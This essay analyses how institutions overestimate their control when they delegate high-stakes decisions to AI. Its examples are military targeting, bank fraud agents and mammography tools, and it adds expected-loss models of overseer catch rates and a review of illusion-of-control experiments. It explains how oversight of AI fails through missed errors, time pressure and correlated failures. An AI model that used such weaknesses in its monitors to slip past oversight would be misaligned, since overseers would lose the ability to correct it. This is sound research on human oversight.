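# Perceived control and the decision to delegate high-stakes authority to AI

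## Control, perceived control and delegation

Perceived control is how far a person or institution believes it can change an outcome. The term comes from psychology, but the belief also affects how much authority armies, banks and governments give to automated systems, a decision they now face regularly. They usually keep some power to step in, and the arrangement looks safe largely because they expect this power to work when they need it.

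A commander who worries about mistakes might still let a headquarters use AI to find and rank targets because the staff promise that a person will approve every strike and can reject anything the software proposes. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, gave the public much the same assurance in March 2026, during the war with Iran. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), adding that AI tools turn work that used to take hours or days into seconds. American forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets in less than two weeks, or roughly one every three minutes around the clock. Many people share that work, so the total doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given strike. Cooper's statement would be true whether the officer making the final decision had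 an hour to check a target or a few seconds, and whether that officer saw the evidence behind it or only a dot on a map.

### Perceived, actual and nominal control

Actual control is the extent to which someone's actions would change the outcome. The commander has a good deal of it if the officers would stop most of the bad strikes, and very little if they would approve nearly every strike. The psychologist Ellen Skinner (1996), in *A guide to constructs of control*, sorted more than a hundred terms from the research literature and made the same distinction between objective and subjective control. Perceived control has two parts, which the encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* calls contingency (the belief that the outcome can be controlled) and competence (the belief that one has the skill to control it). An officer may be certain that the abort key stops the missile but much less certain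 of recognising a bad target. A promise that a person can always override the system addresses only contingency.

A person has an illusion of control when their perceived control exceeds their actual control. People can also underestimate their control, and may then fail to use it.

Nominal control is a formal power to intervene, such as a veto, an off switch or a required signature, whether or not anyone can use it in time and to good effect. It is close to what Aghion and Tirole, in the economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call formal authority, the right to decide. They distinguish this from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their theory, real authority depends on who holds the information, and it shifts towards subordinates when the boss is overloaded or must decide quickly. A manager who signs whatever a better-informed subordinate submits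 still has full formal authority. The same is largely true when the subordinate is replaced by software that reads thousands of reports an hour.

In the extreme case, the formal power has no effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls such powers "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace where nobody acts on the overseer's reports. It distinguishes these from options that are real but unattractive, like halting a whole production line. Most cases lie between a broken button and one that works well, and only a trial will show where. "A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control," said Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

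Anyone can confirm nominal control by reading the manual, but finding out whether people have actual control requires watching them try to use it, preferably on errors they did not expect. This makes it easy to check nominal control and assume actual control, as the commander in the example did.

### Delegators and overseers

Delegation here means giving a system the authority to decide or act, or to produce advice that people normally follow. This definition can include decision-support systems, which recommend decisions that a person formally makes. If that person accepts nearly every recommendation, the software effectively decides nearly every case.

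The Google DeepMind framework *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability together. With automated systems, the software often gets the authority while a person keeps the responsibility. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control in this way, by making people answerable for harm they have no means to prevent.

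The delegator decides whether a system gets authority at all, and the overseer watches it afterwards and may intervene. For example, The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) summarises a bank's case that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, described in June 2026. An AI agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud, drawing on infrastructure that monitors more than 80 million signals a day, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it goes live. The analysts are the overseers, and whoever at the bank agreed to this arrangement is the delegator.

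An analyst must judge whether a particular rule on the screen is any good, while the delegator has to predict how analysts will judge hundreds of rules, some of them late on a Friday and after a long run of good ones. A delegator's perceived control is therefore largely a belief about other people. Most experiments in this field study the overseer by showing someone a piece of advice and recording whether they take it. A delegator can use such results to predict how overseers will behave, but the decision to delegate depends on what delegators actually expect, which these results don't establish.

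One person can hold both roles, or can oversee a system while also using it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool and also corrects it. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must invite only the best candidates and also watch the ranking software for unfairness. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

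Delegators also set the conditions under which overseers work. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the management term "span of control", the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise, and ask how many AI agents one expert can watch without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate. A delegator who doubles the number of agents per expert changes everyone's actual control but not their nominal control.

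### What actual control requires

To stop a harmful error, an overseer must notice it, understand it, and have the power and time to act.

To notice an error, an overseer must first receive some sign of it. Gaube and colleagues point out that signs may be hidden, late or scattered across several screens. Even when a sign is visible, the overseer can miss it if the interface is poor or the shift is long. Boredom is a separate hazard. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles where so little happens that a normal person cannot help losing concentration.

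Understanding means knowing both that the odd output is an error and which response would help. Sterz and colleagues point out that organisations often buy these systems because they expect the systems to outperform their experts, and then appoint the same experts to catch the mistakes. When the system and the expert disagree, the expert has to work out which is wrong, and the system's better record counts against the expert's judgment.

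Power includes the technical means and the permission to use them. It also includes willingness, which Sterz and colleagues list separately under "fitting intentions". An overseer with a full formal veto may still let a doubtful output stand if they must file a report after every override and expect to have no good explanation to put in it. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance also discourage overrides.

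Time differs from the other three because a shortage of it does harm by weakening them. An overseer with only a few seconds to respond to a warning may see it but not work out what it means. If the override is available for only a split second, the overseer also loses the power to use it. How much time is enough depends on the judgment required. A reflex is enough for control when someone sees a factory robot about to crush a colleague and hits the stop button, but not when someone must judge whether a building is still a barracks.

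The overseer must meet all four conditions to stop an error, so moderate weaknesses compound. If an overseer meets each condition nine times in ten, given that they met the ones before, their catch rate (the share of a system's harmful errors that people notice, overrule and stop in time) is about two in three.

An incident from the Iran war shows how uneven the four can be. According to CNN's account, as retold in Keating (2026), *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, the US military was preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst working with AI had reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. How the analyst used AI and how the error was discovered remain unclear. Commanders presumably had full power to call off the operation at any point, but for most of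 that time they had no reason to. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts have always hidden the uncertainty in their sources, and that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about automation usually describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person can interrupt it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without further human involvement once activated. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines a human as in the loop only when actions also come slowly enough for the person to know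 the state of the system and evaluate each recommendation. Having a human in the loop suits trajectory planning. Leaving people out of the loop may be appropriate where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

The practical difference is that if the person does nothing, the action proceeds when they are on the loop but not when they are in it. However, an approver who has stopped paying attention usually clicks yes rather than doing nothing, which removes the protection that approval was supposed to give.

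In the Pentagon's terms, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets itself but is designed to let operators override it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) pairs semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop. Usage is not settled, and *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, applies "semi-autonomous" to systems with a human on the loop.

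The hardware also doesn't determine whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. Anduril, an American defence company, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that in practice an operator must make the final call on each engagement, which puts the person in the loop. Just Security attributes the difference to a policy choice. Speed can instead take a person out of the loop. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome may both allow for human control, but *Warfare* counts them as out of the loop in practice, because a person monitors and reacts much more slowly than the machine.

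A place in the loop is nominal control, and how much actual control it gives depends on the four requirements. Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Kahn (2025) goes further in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, arguing that the phrase "human in the loop" itself gives a false sense of security.

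Kahn also gives a good example of a case where a person should not intervene. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the Navy tells the pilot to keep both hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably and manual correction makes a crash more likely. People still have control over the launch, but they exercised it earlier, when they designed and tested the computer. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls this control by design and distinguishes it from the power to stop an engagement under way. The Financial Stability Board leans towards a similar approach for AI agents in banks. It lists six models of oversight, and for agents it favours "human-in-command", where people set the limits of what an agent may do but do not approve each decision. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong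 at any of them, and nobody could check that many one by one.

### Trusting too much and too little

Overseers can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is following a system's advice, or relying on the absence of a warning, when the available evidence shows that the system is wrong. For example, an overseer who expects the software to flag every problem may ignore one it has not flagged. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative, usually the person's own judgment.

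Trusting a system too much and trusting it too little can both lead to errors. Suppose a system makes a hundred recommendations and five are wrong. An officer who accepts them all lets five errors through, while one who distrusts the system and decides every case alone makes twenty. The officer can do better than the system only by overruling it mostly when it is wrong, and we can't tell whether that is happening from the number of overrides alone.

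The aim is calibration, a match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone who is ninety per cent sure of each recommendation in a set is well calibrated if about nine in ten turn out correct. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust calibration" for trust that fits a system's true capabilities. Delegators also need calibrated expectations of the people who oversee the system. A delegator who expects overseers to stop nine errors in ten has an illusion of control if they stop only four.

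### High stakes and scarce feedback

Authority is high-stakes when its misuse or failure can do harm that is large, fast or irreversible. Fast harm leaves the overseer less time to respond, and irreversible harm rules out the correction that makes most mistakes tolerable. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which anyone can undo, with sending it, executing a financial trade or deleting a database. The Financial Stability Board makes a similar distinction for agents that handle money, recommending human approval or dual authorisation above a threshold value, as The Asian Banker notes.

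High stakes also make false beliefs about control harder to correct. A bank with bad fraud rules will soon find out, because fraud happens every day and customers complain. Disasters are rare, and a long period without one is weak evidence of how rare they are. Suppose a delegator cannot tell whether a system and its overseers will together let through a catastrophe once in a thousand years or once in fifty. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a 99 per cent chance of happening if the arrangement were the safe one, and an 82 per cent chance if it were the dangerous one. A delegator who began by thinking the two equally likely should end the decade believing there is about a 55 per cent chance that the arrangement is the safe one. Even that assumes the system stayed the same for all ten years, which software seldom does.

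People do not always update so modestly. When nothing goes wrong for a while, overseers may develop what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness", a term Sterz and colleagues also use. Actual control then falls while the delegator's confidence grows.

Near misses happen more often than disasters and could fill some of the gap, but they are ambiguous. For example, someone found the error about the Chinese ship before anybody boarded it. A commander inclined to trust human oversight can count that as a success, while another can ask what would have happened if someone had found the error an hour later.

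## A model of the decision to delegate

A small model shows when a false belief about overseers leads a delegator into a bad decision. It is a teaching device with invented numbers. Suppose an institution is considering whether to let an automated system make a certain kind of decision while people oversee it. Let

- *B* be the average benefit, per decision, of delegating instead of leaving the decision to people, after the costs of running and overseeing the system;
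- *p* be the chance that the system makes a harmful error in any one decision;
- *L* be the loss if that error goes through;
- *c* be the catch rate.

An error does harm only if the overseers fail to stop it, so the expected loss per decision is p(1 − c)L. Delegation pays when

B > p(1 − c)L

and the break-even catch rate is 1 − B/(pL).

The cost of oversight can cancel this benefit. Tomašev and colleagues point out that high-consequence tasks may need such rigorous monitoring that a human becomes the cheaper choice. The decision can also depend on the kind of case. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), a person who delegates optimally gives the machine a category of cases only if the machine's expected loss in that category is lower than the person's own. An institution might therefore be right to give a system authority over routine cases but not unusual ones.

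### A worked example

Suppose the system makes a harmful error in 1 per cent of decisions, each error costs $100 million, and delegation brings a benefit of $300,000 per decision. Without oversight, the expected loss is $1 million per decision. The delegator believes that overseers catch 90 per cent of errors, which would cut the expected loss to $100,000. This is less than the benefit, so the institution delegates.

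In fact, the overseers notice only half of the errors. They overrule the system on 80 per cent of those, and 75 per cent of the overrides come in time. The true catch rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 30 per cent. The expected loss is therefore $700,000, so the institution should not have delegated.

| | Believed | Break-even | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Errors that get through, per 1,000 decisions | 1 | 3 | 7 |
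| Expected loss per decision | $100,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Net result per decision | +$200,000 | 0 | −$400,000 |

None of the three steps looks hopeless on its own, which is a good reason to estimate them separately. To catch 90 per cent of errors overall, the overseers would need to succeed about 96.5 per cent of the time at each step. Nuclear safety analysts already break human actions down in a similar way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* divides an action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams before estimating the chance that the action fails.

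### When a wrong belief matters

A false belief about the catch rate changes the decision only if the believed rate and the true rate are on opposite sides of the break-even rate. A delegator who believes the catch rate is 95 per cent when it is actually 75 per cent is still right to delegate, but gains $50,000 per decision instead of the expected $250,000.

Underrating overseers can lead to too little delegation. Suppose they would catch 85 per cent of errors, but the delegator believes they would catch only 60 per cent. The delegator expects to lose $100,000 per decision and refuses to delegate, giving up an actual gain of $150,000. In this example, underrating costs at most $300,000 per decision, the whole benefit of delegating, while overrating can cost up to $700,000. But underrating may last longer, because an institution that never delegates never sees how many errors its overseers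 would catch.

Misjudging the catch rate matters most when the delegator believes it is close to 100 per cent. In the example, each percentage point changes the expected loss by $10,000. A drop from 50 to 49 per cent raises the loss by only 2 per cent, but a drop from 99 to 98 per cent doubles it. Institutions that trust their overseers more can also justify higher stakes. With the same benefit and error rate, an institution that believes the catch rate is 90 per cent can justify risking up to $300 million on each error, and one that believes it is 99 per cent can justify risking $3 billion. If the second institution's true catch rate is 90 per cent, its expected loss is $3 million per decision, ten times the benefit.

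Very high catch rates are also hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that overseers catch at least 70 per cent of errors, an institution needs to see them catch nine in a row. To be equally confident that they catch at least 99 per cent, it needs to see 299 in a row. If one decision in a hundred contains an error, that would take about 30,000 decisions, unless the institution plants errors to test its overseers. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same statistics to ask when a worker can safely stop checking an AI's drafts. If checking is worthwhile only when more than 0.85 per cent of drafts are defective, the worker needs to audit 352 drafts without finding a defect to justify stopping.

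### Catch rates change with the system

So far *c* has been a fixed property of the overseers, but people decide how carefully to check, and they check less carefully when they expect fewer errors.

Lijo models a worker who checks AI drafts for errors. Each extra minute of checking is less likely to find one than the last, and a sensible worker stops when another minute is no longer worth the time. This happens when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to a fixed level, 0.85 per cent in Lijo's example, however bad the drafts were. The worker catches about 92 per cent of the errors if the AI errs in 10 per cent of drafts, but about 58 per cent if a better AI errs in 2 per cent. The number of errors that get through therefore does not fall with the better AI, although a delegator who assumed that the old catch rate still applied would expect it to fall by four-fifths. The exact result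 depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with time, but in Lijo's model a worker who expects fewer errors never checks more.

Lijo tested a related prediction on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. When Lijo told a reviewer that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

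The published model closest to the one above is in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026). Workers in that model choose whether to delegate and how much effort to spend on verification. The best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing, so a tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can flip the choice. Workers and institutions can also have different stakes in the outcome, so a worker who is poor at verification may delegate more than the institution would want, even without holding any false belief.

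The same can happen between an institution and the public. If the institution in the example paid only $40 million of the $100 million loss and other people paid the rest, its own break-even catch rate would fall to 25 per cent. It would then gain from delegating even if it knew that its overseers catch only 30 per cent of errors, so reckless delegation is not proof of an illusion of control.

### Risk compensation

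Suppose the institution trains its overseers better and the catch rate rises from 30 to 50 per cent. The expected loss per decision falls from $700,000 to $500,000. Feeling safer, the institution then doubles the number of decisions it delegates. It now makes two decisions at $500,000 each for every one it made at $700,000, so the total expected loss rises by 43 per cent. This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard makes one feel safer. In this example, the total expected loss rises if the number of decisions grows by more than 40 per cent. If the training had raised perceived control but not the catch rate, doubling the number of decisions would have doubled the total expected loss.

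Expanding can be the right choice for the institution. If the catch rate had risen from 80 to 90 per cent, doubling the number of decisions would have left the total expected loss unchanged and quadrupled the net gain. But anyone who bears the losses without sharing the gains would be no safer than before.

Competition can have a similar effect. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a scenario in which everyone learns how to make AI systems safer, but several years later companies deploy systems that are just as risky as before. The app lets users explore how this can happen in a model of AI competition by Robert Trager and colleagues.

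Compensation is limited when an institution has already delegated everything it usefully can. It has little room to delegate more, so better oversight mostly reduces harm. Experiments are needed to measure how much feeling in control actually increases the risks people take.

### Errors that people and systems share

The catch rate in the formula applies only to cases where the system makes a mistake. Overseers may do much worse on those cases than on average, because cases that are hard for the system are often hard for people too.

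*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives an example with illustrative numbers. A tool marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. Nine in ten cancers are easy to spot, and the rest are difficult. The tool misses 7 per cent of the easy cancers and 41 per cent of the difficult ones. The reader catches 82 per cent of the easy cancers that the tool misses, but only 10 per cent of the difficult ones it misses.

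Averaging those two rates over all cancers gives the reader a catch rate of 75 per cent. But difficult cancers make up a large share of the tool's misses, and the reader catches only 54 per cent of the cancers that the tool misses. At the worked example's break-even rate of 70 per cent, a catch rate of 75 per cent would justify delegation, but 54 per cent would not. The chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Here tool and reader both miss 4.8 per cent of cancers, compared with 2.6 per cent if their failures were independent.

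Real readers showed a similar pattern in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). Twenty readers used such a tool on a set of cases that included many cancers it had missed. They correctly recalled 81 per cent of the cancers the tool had marked correctly but only 21 per cent of those it had left unmarked. A separate group of 19 readers saw the same X-rays without the tool's output and recalled 90 and 46 per cent respectively. The unmarked cancers were evidently harder for people to detect, and the lack of a mark seems to have made readers even more likely to miss them. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

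Shared failures also limit what an institution gains by adding safeguards. Two overseers who each catch 30 per cent of errors will together catch 51 per cent if their misses are independent, but still only 30 per cent if they miss the same errors. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

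Nuclear analysts allow for partial dependence between human actions. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park describe a standard method that adjusts the failure probability of one action for the influence of an earlier one, using five levels of dependence from zero to complete.

People can also change their behaviour because another safeguard exists. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding security forces at nuclear sites can increase the risk through common-mode error (failures with a shared cause), social shirking (leaving the work to others) and overcompensation. A simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of these mechanisms. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that it is wrong to assume that guards don't affect each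 other's performance, and extended the point to almost any safety-critical staffing decision.

### Wrong overrides and changing error rates

Overseers could reach a catch rate of 100 per cent by overruling every decision, but in the example 99 in 100 of those overrides would be wrong. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) therefore includes false alarms as well as misses in its rule for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. If overseers wrongly overrule 10 per cent of the system's sound decisions, and each wrong override costs $300,000, this adds about $30,000 per decision and raises the break-even catch rate from 70 to 73 per cent.

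The system's error rate can also rise without the institution noticing. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that oversight can hide the rise from anyone who judges the system by its corrected results. If the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent while the overseers improve from catching half of the errors to catching three-quarters, the error rate after correction stays at 0.5 per cent, but the institution depends much more heavily on its overseers.

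Errors may cluster too. An AI agent that makes a false claim may use it as a premise for its next step. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones in two sets of agent records, though they call the analyses exploratory. If one error temporarily raised the chance of another to 3 per cent, the break-even catch rate would rise to 90 per cent during that time. An institution could take back control until the risk falls, but Yan and colleagues note that incidents can accumulate first if detection is late.

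### Catastrophic losses

In an expected-loss calculation, a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million counts the same as a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $100 billion. Most institutions could not survive the second loss, and a long run of good decisions afterwards cannot make up for it.

Even the $100 million loss in the worked example might ruin a smaller firm. The chance of at least one such loss in a hundred decisions is about 10 per cent at the believed catch rate of 90 per cent, but about 50 per cent at the true rate of 30 per cent. A firm in that position might cap its chance of ruin, whatever the expected gain. Yan and colleagues instead penalise volatility as well as expected loss.

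If an institution caps the chance of disaster at one in a million per decision, and the system errs once in a hundred decisions, overseers would have to catch 99.99 per cent of errors. To confirm that rate with 95 per cent confidence, they would have to catch about 30,000 errors in a row. The institution would therefore do better to make the system less error-prone or to limit the damage any one error can do.

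## Laboratory experiments on the illusion of control

Delegators may overrate their overseers or underrate them, and which is more likely depends partly on whether people usually overestimate their own control. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly with lotteries, dice and flashing lights. These tasks have little in common with overseeing a machine, but the experimenter knows exactly how much control each participant has, which is rarely possible in a bank or an army.

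### Langer's lotteries

The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" in a 1975 paper, *The Illusion of Control*. *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes that paper's best-known study. Office workers paid a dollar for a lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Of the 53 buyers, 27 picked their own card and 26 took one the experimenter gave them. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had picked their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. Every ticket had the same chance of winning a prize of $53, so each was worth about $1.

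Langer argued that people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance has features they know from games of skill. Choice is one such feature, and Langer identified three more, including competition and familiarity. People bet more against a nervous opponent than a confident one, although luck alone decided who won. They were also less willing to exchange tickets that carried familiar symbols.

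The last feature was involvement. Some players learned their three lottery numbers one at a time over several days, while others learned them all at once. On the day of the draw, Langer offered to swap each ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of the more involved players, 64 per cent kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Here the apparent illusion was harmful, since everyone who refused the swap gave up a better chance of winning.

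People who chose their own lottery tickets could ask more for them without thinking them more likely to win. Some may have picked a favourite football player and wanted to keep the card. People also expect to feel worse if they give up a winning ticket they chose themselves. Clark and Wohl add that people often value things more once they own them.

Langer defined the illusion of control as an expectation of success higher than the true odds justify. A person can have that expectation without believing that their own actions improved the odds, so even someone who thinks their lottery ticket is lucky might not feel in control.

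Researchers soon had difficulty replicating the results. Clark and Wohl recount that Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to reproduce Langer's effects on confidence and betting using coin tosses and dice. The blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) reports that four experiments by Kühberger and colleagues in 1995 also failed to replicate the effect of choice. Filippin and Crosetto found no illusion of control in *Click’n’Roll* (2016), in which players could earn real money, and noted that economists' experiments have generally found little or no support for it.

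Presson and Benassi (1996) and Stefan and David (2013) are meta-analyses of experiments on the illusion of control. Pooling many experiments gives a more precise estimate of the average effect, but it can't remove a flaw that the experiments share. If people who chose their lottery tickets ask for higher prices because they like those tickets, averaging twenty such experiments gives a better estimate of that liking rather than of an illusion of control.

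### Judging control over a light

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked about control more directly in 1979. Students could press a button or leave it alone, and then a green light either came on or did not. After many rounds, the students estimated how much control they had over the light. Their actual control was the difference that pressing made:

control = P(light, if pressed) − P(light, if not pressed)

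If the light comes on 75 per cent of the time whether or not the student presses the button, the student has no control over it. Students who were not depressed nevertheless tended to report some control when the light came on often or when they wanted it to. They underestimated their control when they did have some but the outcome was unwelcome.

*Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience Those Events* describes the same pattern in a task where people press one of two keys to make a happy face appear. Which key they press makes no difference, but people report having some control when the face appears 75 per cent of the time and little or none when it appears 25 per cent of the time.

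The formula may explain why people make this mistake. To work out how much control they have, people must compare what happens when they act with what happens when they don't. But someone who wants the light on will press the button nearly every time, and so has little idea what would have happened otherwise. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* presents the illusion as a special case of a more general error, in which people see a cause where there is none. This error does not require a wish to feel powerful, since it can arise in people who only hear that someone took a fake medicine and felt better. It may also be possible to train people out of such false causal beliefs.

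None of these experiments tested institutions, but an institution that uses a reliable system under human oversight is in a similar position. Nearly every decision turns out well with overseers present, and the institution seldom runs the system without them, so it has almost no unsupervised decisions for comparison.

Alloy and Abramson's paper became famous for another result, that depressed students judged their control with surprising accuracy. This led to the theory of "depressive realism", the idea that depressed people are sadder but wiser. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory again with 246 online workers and 134 students. Participants played 40 rounds, and the researchers varied how much control they had, as HealthDay reported. The researchers found no evidence that depressive symptoms were related to illusory control or overconfidence.

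Alloy objected that the team had recreated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings, according to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*. Alloy also said that depressive realism had only ever appeared under certain conditions. Research on patients is consistent with the failed replication, however. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* found that depressed patients were consistently more negative than other people. When they did look more accurate, as when nobody had any control and a low estimate was therefore right, it was largely because they had applied the wrong rule to poorer information.

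This dispute is about whether depressed people judge control better than others do. The finding that people tend to infer control from frequent success doesn't depend on the answer. It is still unclear how general that tendency is, and *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (2020) questions the common claim that people are insensitive to how much control they have.

### Early success

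The order of successes may matter as well as their number. In another 1975 experiment, Langer and Jane Roth asked people to predict 30 coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone was right half the time. People whose correct guesses came mostly at the start expected to do better in future than people whose correct guesses were spread out. Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment online in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2022), after preregistering their hypotheses and analysis. They found the same effect, but it was smaller than they expected. *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists this as a success and a second experiment by the same team as mixed.

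Older results are less consistent. In *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, Ejova and colleagues count four experiments in which early success produced the strongest sense of control and one in which late success did. They also warn that some of the effect may arise because people misremember how often they succeeded.

People's overall rate of success seems to affect their expectations even when they know the process is random. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (2025) found that people who had predicted coin tosses well expected to keep doing well, although they firmly believed each toss was fifty-fifty. If delegators react to trial periods the same way, a lucky first month could raise their confidence too much.

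### Seventeen experiments on choice

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) posed the largest challenge to Langer in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* They ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people, and say they had fully expected to find a robust effect.

In the first nine experiments, some people chose an option and others received one at random. The options were equally good, so choosing brought no advantage. The researchers varied most other details. They asked people how likely they felt they were to win and also let them bet real money. They used dice and a roulette wheel, and made the odds hard to calculate or left them unclear. In the last two experiments, people chose among identical-looking chocolates that might have different flavours.

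| Study | Task | Measure | Choosers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three numbers on a die | Felt chance of winning (1–9) | 5.49 | 5.45 |
| 2 | Three numbers on a die | Confidence (1–7) | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| 3 | One number on a die | Average bet | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| 4 | A colour on a roulette wheel | Average bet | $0.12 | $0.11 |
| 5 | Two numbers that must both win | Average bet | $0.26 | $0.28 |
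| 6 | One number in six, unclear odds | Average bet | $0.27 | $0.26 |
| 7 | One number in ten, unclear odds | Average bet | $0.27 | $0.28 |
| 8 | An imagined chocolate | Expected happiness (1–9) | 5.90 | 6.19 |
| 9 | A real chocolate | Expected satisfaction (1–9) | 6.03 | 5.94 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and they do not consistently favour the choosers. The first two studies had about 800 participants each, so an effect larger than about 0.16 standard deviations is unlikely. That is far smaller than Langer's effect, where choosers asked for more than four times as much money as non-choosers. In these two studies, it also made no difference whether people chose before or after the computer had drawn the winning number.

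Klusowski and colleagues ran two more experiments to check whether their questions and bets were too crude to pick up an illusion. In these, choice sometimes gave people real control. In one lottery, all six numbers had a 35 per cent chance of winning, and people who chose their number bet 18 cents on average, the same as people who did not. In another, the chances ran from 10 per cent for the number 1 to 60 per cent for the number 6. Choosers could pick a better number, and they bet 25 cents, while the others bet 20 cents. With chocolates, choice raised expected satisfaction from 6.04 to 7.84 when labels showed the flavours, but made no significant difference when there were no labels.

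The betting check is better at ruling out a large illusion of control than a small one. Picking the best number raised the chance of winning by 25 percentage points over the average, yet bets rose by only 5 cents. At that rate, an illusion that raised the perceived chance of winning by two or three percentage points would raise bets by about half a cent, which these experiments could easily have missed.

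A difference of about that size did appear when the researchers asked for percentages. In the next experiments, a prize was in one of several identical boxes. With two boxes, participants who chose their own gave it a 51 per cent chance on average, and those who did not choose gave theirs 49 per cent. The figures were 36 and 32 per cent with three boxes, and 28 and 26 per cent with four. In a further experiment, the researchers stressed that each of three boxes was equally likely to win, and the gap was still 2 points. It disappeared when people had to say only whether their box was more, less or equally likely to win compared with the others. In each experiment, at least three-quarters of participants gave their box exactly its fair chance.

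Klusowski and colleagues suggested that people who choose may report better odds because they pick the option they already thought most likely to win. Suppose three boxes are equally likely to win, but a quarter of people believe that the middle one has a 50 per cent chance and the others 25 per cent each. If these people can choose, they all take the middle box and report a 50 per cent chance. If the experimenter assigns boxes at random, only a third of them get the middle box, and the group's average report is about 33 per cent. Everyone else knows that the odds are equal and reports 33.3 per cent either way. The average across all participants is therefore 37.5 per cent with choice and 33.3 per cent without it. The gap looks like an illusion produced by choosing, although choosing changed no one's beliefs.

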